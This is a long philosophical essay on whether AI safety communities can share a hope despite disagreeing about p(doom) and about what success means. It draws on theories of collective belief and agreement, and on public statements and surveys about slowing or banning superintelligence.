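The members disagree about how likely the world is to survive but agree that cooperation raises the chance by two percentage points. If doom means that everybody dies, those two points save 160 million of the world's about 8 billion people in expectation, by either Ana's or Esther's estimate. The gain can seem large to both of them, because Ana thinks cooperation cuts the risk of doom by two fifths, from 5 percent to 3, and Esther thinks it raises the chance of survival by two fifths, from 5 percent to 7.

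All five can therefore have the same hope, that their joint work will make the difference between doom and survival. Each of them gives this a 2 percent chance, assuming the work can't also do harm. Ana thinks the work is very unlikely to be decisive because the world will probably survive anyway, and Esther thinks so because it probably won't survive whatever they do. If success means making the difference, premise 3 is true of the whole group, and the argument depends on whether a person can hope for something with a 2 percent chance. Mason and Pettit both allow this, as does the minimal definition.

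The agreement among the five depends on my assumption that they all expect the same two-point gain from joint work, and real members might differ. If each thought that joint work removed a tenth of the risk, Esther would expect a gain of 9.5 points and Ana only half a point. Or Esther might think the problem is so hard that the work adds almost nothing. A group that wants to know whether its members have reason to work together should ask them what they think the work adds, as well as their p(doom). The summit survey covered risk, timing and priorities for resources, but not what members thought the work would add.

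### When majorities contradict each other

If the average of members' credences is a view that no member holds, the group could vote instead. But *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows that voting can lead a group to contradict itself even when each member is consistent. The paper covers not credences but yes-or-no judgments, such as those three members of a safety organisation might make about whether researchers will find a reliable alignment method and whether companies will use it.

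| Member | Will researchers find a method? | Will companies use it? | Will both happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | Yes | No | No |
| Gus | No | Yes | No |
| Hal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three think researchers will find a method, and two think companies will use it, but only Hal thinks both will happen. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. If three judges vote separately on whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, she may lose a case she would have won if they had voted directly on whether she was liable.

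With three questions, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Two think the danger is serious, two think the protection would work, and two think they can bear the loss. A majority therefore accepts each reason for the sacrifice, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

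A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, treat every claim the same way, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. A group has to give up at least one of these.

Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose will often have to accept conclusions that most of their members reject. His example is a political party that has promised to spend more on defence without raising taxes. If its members then vote to spend more on everything else as well, nobody will take the party seriously, so its earlier judgments must usually determine its later ones. Pettit says that a group that reasons this way has a mind of its own, though he doesn't mean that it is conscious. Faye, Gus and Hal's organisation could therefore be optimistic even though two of its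 three members are not, which is another reason to doubt that a group's hope depends on how many of its members hope.

Whether the organisation should act on that optimism depends on who knows what. The law determines which questions decide a court case, but forecasters have no similar rule for combining their views. If Faye is an expert on alignment methods and Gus on companies, each has said yes about the subject they know best, and the group has some reason to trust both answers. If their expertise is the other way round, each is pessimistic about their own subject, and the group would be wrong to let the majority overrule them.

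The decision also depends on what the group would do. Suppose Faye thinks there is an 80 percent chance that researchers will find a method, and a 30 percent chance that companies will use it if it is found. Gus has the same figures in reverse, and Hal says 80 percent for each. Faye and Gus therefore put the chance of both happening at 24 percent, and Hal puts it at 64 percent. All three could agree to fund the research for another year, because a 24 percent chance of preventing catastrophe is worth a lot of effort. But they shouldn't tell a government that the problem will be solved.

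A yes-or-no vote hides these differences, and it can mislead even a single careful person. Someone who gives each of the two steps a 70 percent chance of success would vote yes on both. But the chance that both succeed is 70 percent of 70 percent, or 49 percent, so she should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one will fail.

Voting on each step also gives members a reason to misreport what they think. If Faye doesn't want the group to sound optimistic, she can vote no on whether researchers will find a method, even though she believes they will. Her vote changes the majority on that question from yes to no.

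### Estimates that threaten the work

A community that relies on hope may start to punish members whose estimates threaten that hope, since grim estimates could make people give up and cheerful ones could make them think nobody needs their work. If members learn to keep such estimates to themselves, the community will become worse at judging the danger, which is a large part of its job.

Gilbert's theory helps explain how this could happen among friendly people. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, imagines that Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When Joe says he is about to prove an important theorem, Betty mustn't look amazed, at least in front of him. Andersen (2017) explains that members who express a contrary belief give the others standing to rebuke them, and the group may even ostracise them. On Gilbert's account, collective beliefs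 can therefore slow scientific change. Researchers who had jointly committed to believing they would succeed would be in Betty's position whenever a result was bad, though not if they had committed only to the goal.

Pettit's account has a related weakness. He says someone with substantial hope may refuse to hear all the evidence against it, because the hope might not survive. That is reasonable for a patient who already knows her prognosis and wants to get on with her life. But a safety researcher can't ask her colleagues to spare her the evidence, because it may be a reason to change the plan.

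*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a 2025 online post, describes an AI safety researcher the writer had met who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, without special effort. Whenever the researcher told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The writer agreed that a 1 percent chance of something so bad matters a great deal, but thought that a person whose top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important should notice the change, and that other people should let him step back.

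This is a second-hand report of one person's experience, and nobody seems to have threatened him. His colleagues may have had good reason to doubt his forecast. One commenter pointed out that the forecast was a minority opinion, and the writer agreed that people should be considerably less certain than that.

The colleagues' question leads to the same advice however likely the researcher thinks doom is, so it gives people little reason to estimate the odds carefully. The colleagues could tell even a researcher who was 99 percent sure of doom to keep working for the sake of the 1 percent chance of survival. That advice is good only if the researcher has nothing more useful to do, and the post suggests several alternatives, including work on how society could use safe AI responsibly and how to avoid mistreating AI systems that can suffer.

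Some reasons for leaving are probably easier to give than others. Gilbert notes that if José tells Marta he can't walk any further, she will normally accept it, but she may object if he simply announces that he is going home. A researcher who leaves because of burnout is like José when he can't walk any further, while one who leaves because he thinks the problem will solve itself has to defend that forecast to people who have built their careers on the opposite view.

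Departures can also change a group's apparent opinion, even when nobody is under pressure or has learned anything new about AI. If Ana decides the world will be fine and leaves the group of five, the mean p(doom) of the remaining four rises from 37.8 to 46 percent. If Esther gives up and leaves instead, it falls to 23.5 percent.

### Belief, acceptance and stepping back

McGeer would say that a community that punishes honest estimates is hoping badly rather than too much. She thinks people can't live a human life without hope, so the useful question is how to hope well. Responsive hope requires seeing the obstacles clearly, and a colleague with a grim forecast may help with that. This is a good standard, but people may fail to meet it without realising, as the banker Bulstrode does in *Middlemarch*.

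A more practical answer is to separate belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to plan and act on it, whether or not one believes it. In Pettit's example, a homeowner believes that the work will cost $100,000 but accepts, for planning, that it will cost $110,000. A research team could accept until the end of the year that its method can work, while anonymously collecting members' real estimates of the method's chances.

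Some philosophers think that so-called group beliefs are always acceptances, since groups adopt their views to serve their goals. Gilbert argues against them in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, rejecting their claim that group beliefs don't aim at the truth. She thinks that something else better deserves the name "collective acceptance". If she is right, a group can have both beliefs and acceptances, and it needs to make clear which is which. A safety institute that plans on a hopeful assumption should not present it as a finding in its reports.

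Keeping the two apart is difficult, as Yudkowsky warned. Anonymous surveys offer only partial protection, because people also discuss their views over lunch and at job interviews.

The cheerful researcher's case is harder for this answer to handle, because his colleagues already separated belief from acceptance. By his account, they mostly didn't try to convince him that alignment was hard, but asked him to keep working as if it might be, whatever he believed. He could state his estimate, but it wasn't supposed to affect what he did, and a community gains little from honest estimates that can never change its plans.

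People working on AI safety may not find out whether their assumption was right until it is too late to act on it, whereas a homeowner learns whether she needed the extra $10,000 when she gets the builder's bill. People working on AI safety therefore need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Esther could agree, for example, to drop their project if most of them came to think that it lowered the risk by less than half a point. Pettit compares hope to a plan that people keep to unless they get new evidence, and by agreeing on a rule like this, the five would decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

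Some people will still conclude that they should leave. The 2025 post calls for the community to support them while they step back and work out what else to do. A researcher who expects to keep her friends if she leaves has less reason to adjust her estimate so that she can stay.

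## Whether a community can share a hope while disagreeing about what success is

Ana and Esther could share a project despite their very different estimates of p(doom), because they wanted the same thing from it. Suppose instead that Ana hopes for a safe superintelligence within ten years and Esther hopes nobody ever builds one. Their group finds a method that makes advanced AI easier to control, and companies respond by building faster. Ana is delighted, but Esther may agree that the method lowers the risk and still feel she has helped bring about what she was trying to prevent.

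Disagreements about the odds and disagreements about the aim are easy to confuse because both can become arguments over whether to go ahead. Suppose Ana and Esther learn for certain that a superintelligence would harm nobody. If Esther drops her objection, they disagreed only about the odds, and better evidence could have settled it. If she still objects, perhaps because she doesn't want people to live alongside something that makes every important decision better than they can, she and Ana want different futures.

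### Three hopes in one field

Some members of AI safety communities hope that developers will stop building more powerful systems. Others hope that a careful developer will build a safe superintelligence soon, before a careless one builds a dangerous one. Still others mainly want power over AI to be spread widely, so that no company or government can use it to rule everyone else.

A person can hold more than one of these hopes, such as a halt now and a safe superintelligence in fifty years. But the hopes conflict in practice. Governments might need sweeping powers over computer chips to enforce a halt, which would alarm people who fear concentrated power. Giving everyone access to the most capable models would spread power but make a halt almost impossible to enforce.

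The February 2026 summit survey asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power permanently, and the average answer was +0.78. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Respondents who expected AI capable of automating most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

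These answers are about where additional money should go, not what future someone wants. A member could vote for less work on misaligned AI because she thinks it already gets plenty of money. One critic guessed that some respondents had asked for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget. The critic also pointed out that widely read memos at the summit had promoted work on human takeover.

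The written comments are better evidence of different aims. One of the respondents who didn't equate AI being in charge with disempowerment gave the example of humanity deliberately handing over control to a successor species. Someone who hopes that humans stay in charge would call the same future a failure. Another respondent expected that ceding control would go badly whatever alignment methods people used, but this is a claim about what is likely rather than what would count as success.

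### A commitment to look for justice together

The philosopher Titus Stahl, in *Why Politics Needs Hope (But No Longer Inspires It)*, sets a demanding standard for sharing a political hope, which he thinks aims at social justice and belongs to citizens collectively. He starts from John Rawls's view that people in a modern society will never agree on what is ultimately valuable. They can therefore expect their government to pursue only principles that all reasonable people accept, such as basic human rights and democratic decision-making.

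Stahl thinks citizens can still hope for more than they can expect. If they hope together that they will one day agree on a more ambitious kind of justice, each can see that the others think she deserves a place in it. This supports her self-respect even while they disagree about what that justice would be.

Stahl thinks citizens need a shared commitment to exploring ambitious projects of justice, but they don't have to agree on the details. He thinks Western democracies have lost that commitment because a sizable minority rejects the idea of asking for more. A citizen can still hope that these people will change their minds, but she can't share that hope with them.

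Blöser and colleagues contrast Stahl with Howard, who follows Rawls and thinks people should limit their political hopes to what all reasonable fellow citizens could publicly affirm. Under that limit, people in AI safety might have little to hope for besides survival.

By Stahl's standard, Ana and Esther could hope together if both were committed to working out what a good future with AI would be. Ana could agree to this easily, but Esther could agree only if a world without superintelligence remained a possible answer. If Ana has already ruled out that answer because she thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway, she is asking Esther to help plan a future around a technology that Esther doesn't want anyone to build.

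Stahl's conclusion seems too strong in one respect. The minority's refusal prevents the whole society from hoping together, but the citizens who share the commitment can still hope with one another.

### Agreeing on a step without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together by reaching incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper principles. A law to protect endangered species can win support from people who believe they have duties to nature, people who want stable ecosystems, and people who hope that some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

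One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, and no one had the evidence to work out how well each possible sentence would deter people. They gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

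Sunstein doesn't think agreement makes a decision good. A rule that forbids anyone under 20 to work would be terrible even if everyone agreed on what it meant. The commission may likewise have copied the prejudices of earlier judges. But he thinks a society of people with different values could hardly function without such agreements, partly because they make it easier to accept losing. When judges avoid grand theories, the losing side will "lose a decision, but not the world", and can try again in another case.

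This advantage is much weaker in AI safety. If Esther believes that the next system could kill everyone and others decide to build it anyway, she may never get another chance to object. She therefore has less reason to accept defeat than a litigant who loses and can wait for another case.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They want people concerned about present harms, such as discriminatory algorithms, to cooperate with people concerned about much more advanced AI. Both groups could support rules on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and action is urgent.

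They also warn that such an agreement can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which hides the disagreement without leading anyone to act.

The summit's respondents seem to have had some room for agreements of this kind, since people who fear a dictator and people who fear a rogue AI can both want governments to pay attention. When respondents chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, their top choices included advocacy, policy, and US-China relations. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

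People can also hope together for a step they agree on. Suppose Ana, Esther and their colleague Dev, who wants power spread widely, campaign for a law that would let inspectors into AI companies. They all want the law, consider it possible, and depend on one another's promises to get it passed. Lacelle-Webster could count this as hoping with others. But once the law passes, Ana may want inspectors to certify systems as safe to build, while Esther may want them to stop companies from building.

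### A broad coalition against one company

In November 2026, a far more varied group agreed on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort, and the statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

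The signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to stop the race, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. Effective accelerationism is a movement to advance technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety calls the signatories a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which is a fair description.

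The text combines several complaints, so people with different fears can sign it. A reader who fears extinction can sign because of the race, and one who fears a monopoly can sign because of the charge that Anthropic lobbied for self-serving regulation. If Anthropic stopped its research, presumably Soares would want its rivals to stop too, while Verdon would want them to carry on. They share a judgement about the company and perhaps a hope that it will not gain too much power, but little else.

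The statement also sets some members of AI safety communities against others. Anthropic employs many of the field's researchers, and some of them may feel the coalition is attacking their way of making AI safer.

### Whether vivid pictures help

If agreement on a step doesn't last, members might look for a future they can all picture. *Imaginative Hope* (Huber, 2024) begins with the legal scholar Maxim Bönnemann's visit to Kyiv in autumn 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion. The politicians and activists he met preferred to talk about rebuilding the country, reforming its constitution and perhaps joining the European Union. Huber suggests that they stayed hopeful by imagining themselves in a Ukraine that had survived the war.

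Huber thinks imagination helps people hope when a goal is distant and many of them have to work for it, because they can see their own small efforts as part of a success they may not live to enjoy. A speech, a story or a mural can also give a movement's members a common picture to discuss. He doesn't think all hope needs imagination, since a person can hope for chocolate pudding in the cafeteria without picturing it.

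The same picture can divide a community's members. Huber accepts that a movement may need to start with a vague aim so that different people can join. When it begins to make demands, it has to fill in the details, and this can serve as a "reality check" that shows members they wanted different things. An individual can make a similar discovery. In an example Huber borrows, an actor hopes to play Blanche in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, imagines what the role would do to her mood, and finds she no longer wants it.

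Ana, Dev and Esther could each describe an ordinary Tuesday in 2060. In Ana's, an AI system has cured her mother's dementia and runs most of the economy. In Dev's, every town has its own AI and none can dominate the others. In Esther's, computers are about as capable as they were in 2026, and international inspectors keep them that way. Dev might notice that he is as frightened of Esther's inspectors as of Ana's single system.

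That discussion would be unpleasant, but it would be better to have it before their campaign succeeds than afterwards. People like these three tend to unite over the details of the next step and divide over the details of the final result. They can reasonably put off discussing the final result while they work on the inspection law, but not when a decision would make one of the three futures permanent.

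Another danger of vivid pictures is that imagining success can make it seem more likely. Huber takes this worry seriously and advises people to check their beliefs against the evidence between sessions of imagining. A team that spends its annual retreat describing a wonderful future should probably wait a few days before estimating the chance of reaching it.

### Four possible common hopes

To unite AI safety communities, a hope would have to appeal to people who want a halt, people who want safe superintelligence soon, and people who want power spread widely. It would also have to be specific enough to give them something to do. The table covers four candidates.

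| Possible common hope | People who want a halt | People who want safe superintelligence soon | People who want power spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a lasting dictatorship could satisfy it |
| The decision stays open | Yes, unless they want to rule out superintelligence for good | Yes, if the delay is short | Yes, if no small group controls the delay |
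| Governments ban superintelligence until certain conditions hold | Yes, though some would want a permanent ban | Mostly no | It depends on who enforces the ban |
| Members do their work well, whatever happens | Yes, if the work doesn't speed up development | Yes | Yes, if the work doesn't help one company to dominate |

### Survival and the 2023 statement

The best-known attempt to unite people around survival is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its one sentence called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

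Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Bengio signed it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune (2023) noted that the new statement hardly had more nuance, but that it did not call for a pause.

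The statement's organisers wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. This was worth doing, because people who privately worry about a risk may keep quiet if they think nobody else is worried. But people who share a hope for survival can still disagree about what to do next. Altman could sign and keep building more powerful systems while a campaigner who had also signed kept trying to stop him, each believing their own plan gave humanity the better chance.

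In a later paper, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreement on an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on a particular practice. People who write constitutions often need the abstract kind and leave others to argue over what the phrase requires. The 2023 statement is also an abstract agreement, but no court exists to decide what it requires of its signatories.

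### Keeping the decision open

Members who disagree about what success is might still share the hope that nobody does anything irreversible about superintelligence before people have had a proper chance to decide. Someone who wants a halt can welcome the delay, and someone who wants a safe superintelligence can still hope to build one later.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement called for preparation because companies thought they might be close to automating AI research itself. Notebookcheck stresses that it did not ask anybody to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

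The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so about 98 percent worked at four companies. The statement was meant for employees, so the list can't show whether campaigners for a halt would accept the statement's aim. It does show that many people who build these systems want someone to be able to slow that work down.

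Support for slowing down grew in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #81* (2026) that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. An Anthropic spokesperson said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

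Ana and Esther could help build the brakes and still disagree about when to use them. Esther thinks each more capable model makes the decision harder to reverse. Ana thinks a long delay could also settle the decision, by giving a less careful developer time to catch up. A permanent halt would settle it too, so people who want one can share this hope only for a while. Even so, this hope is the most promising of the four, because it gives people with different aims shared work while they still disagree.

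### A ban with conditions

In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted the signatures from eight AI companies. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The only chief executive on the list was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI.

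The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement about extinction, but two years later they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on the technology their companies were racing to build. A missing signature doesn't prove that someone refused, since people may dislike the wording or avoid open letters altogether. But all three had signed the earlier statement, and it is hard to believe that none of them had heard of this one.

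Fewer people hope for a ban than hope for survival, but those who do have much more they can work on. They can draft a treaty, lobby for it and find out which countries might agree. A milder policy could attract some of the people who don't support a ban. In September 2026, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence", while saying that he had never thought people should ban innovation. Ana could support his treaty. Esther might support it as a first step, or she might oppose it because it assumes that someone will build superintelligence.

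### Doing the work well

Members who want different futures could still hope that they and their colleagues will do honest and careful work. They could hope for this at any p(doom), and much of what it requires is up to them. This hope resembles Yudkowsky's advice to aim for a dignified failure, but people who expect to succeed can share it too.

People can share a hope that AI safety work goes well and still disagree about what "well" means. An engineer at an AI company may do excellent work on controlling a new model, while a campaigner may think that the better this work is, the sooner the company will release something dangerous. They can agree that researchers should report bad results and keep their promises, but not on whether the engineer should be doing that job.

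This hope also offers little to people outside the field. They might respect researchers who worked honestly and failed to prevent a catastrophe, but most would much rather the researchers had succeeded.

### Hoping on behalf of everyone

The October 2025 statement is unusual in asking for public support as well as scientific agreement. The summit survey reports the views of 59 people, and "Pacing the Frontier" reports the views of a little over a thousand employees. Everyone else will have to live with the result. Critics of Rorty's talk of solidarity asked who gets to say "we" when so many people have had no part in the conversation.

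A small group doesn't always need permission to hope for other people's benefit. A surgical team can hope that an unconscious patient lives. But if the patient is awake and the team hopes to try a dangerous operation that might greatly improve his life, his wishes matter, however good the surgeons are. Similarly, experts don't need a vote to hope that humanity survives. A superintelligence that might transform everyone's life is more like the dangerous operation. So is a permanent halt to AI development, since it could deny people cures they would have taken a risk to get.

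Huber discusses the old objection that a theorist who designs an ideal society takes the choice away from the people who would live in it. He replies that imagining a better society doesn't take that choice away if everyone concerned can challenge the vision and help change it. AI safety communities don't yet meet that condition, so even a very detailed description of a good future by their few thousand specialists could reflect only what those specialists want.

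People would need some say in what a hope about AI aims for in order to share it, rather than receive it from their leaders. A campaigner who uses Americans' worries about jobs and electricity bills to win votes for a treaty to prevent human extinction has gained allies, but she hasn't let them help decide what counts as success. If they helped decide, they might not accept a future in which humanity survives but most people have no work or income.

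People would also need honest estimates of the risk and a way to act on them, such as voting on a treaty or questioning AI companies at a public hearing. They would have to be able to say no, and companies and governments would have to take that answer seriously. They wouldn't need to understand how a model works, just as a patient doesn't need to know how to perform surgery.

Asking the public won't resolve the disagreement. Some citizens will want a halt, others will want the cures as soon as possible, and some will think the whole subject is nonsense. "Strong" support also doesn't specify how many people must agree, or in which countries. A majority of Americans could approve a superintelligence that most of the world never had a chance to vote on.

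Future generations can't take part in the decision. The literary critic Bruce Robbins, in his essay *Hope*, compares them to non-residents, who can't vote in a country's elections even though they suffer the consequences. This is a good reason to keep the decision open for them. But delay has drawbacks for people alive now. A woman with an incurable disease might live to see a treatment if AI developed faster, and she could reasonably ask how many years of her life she should give up so that people who don't exist yet can make the choice.
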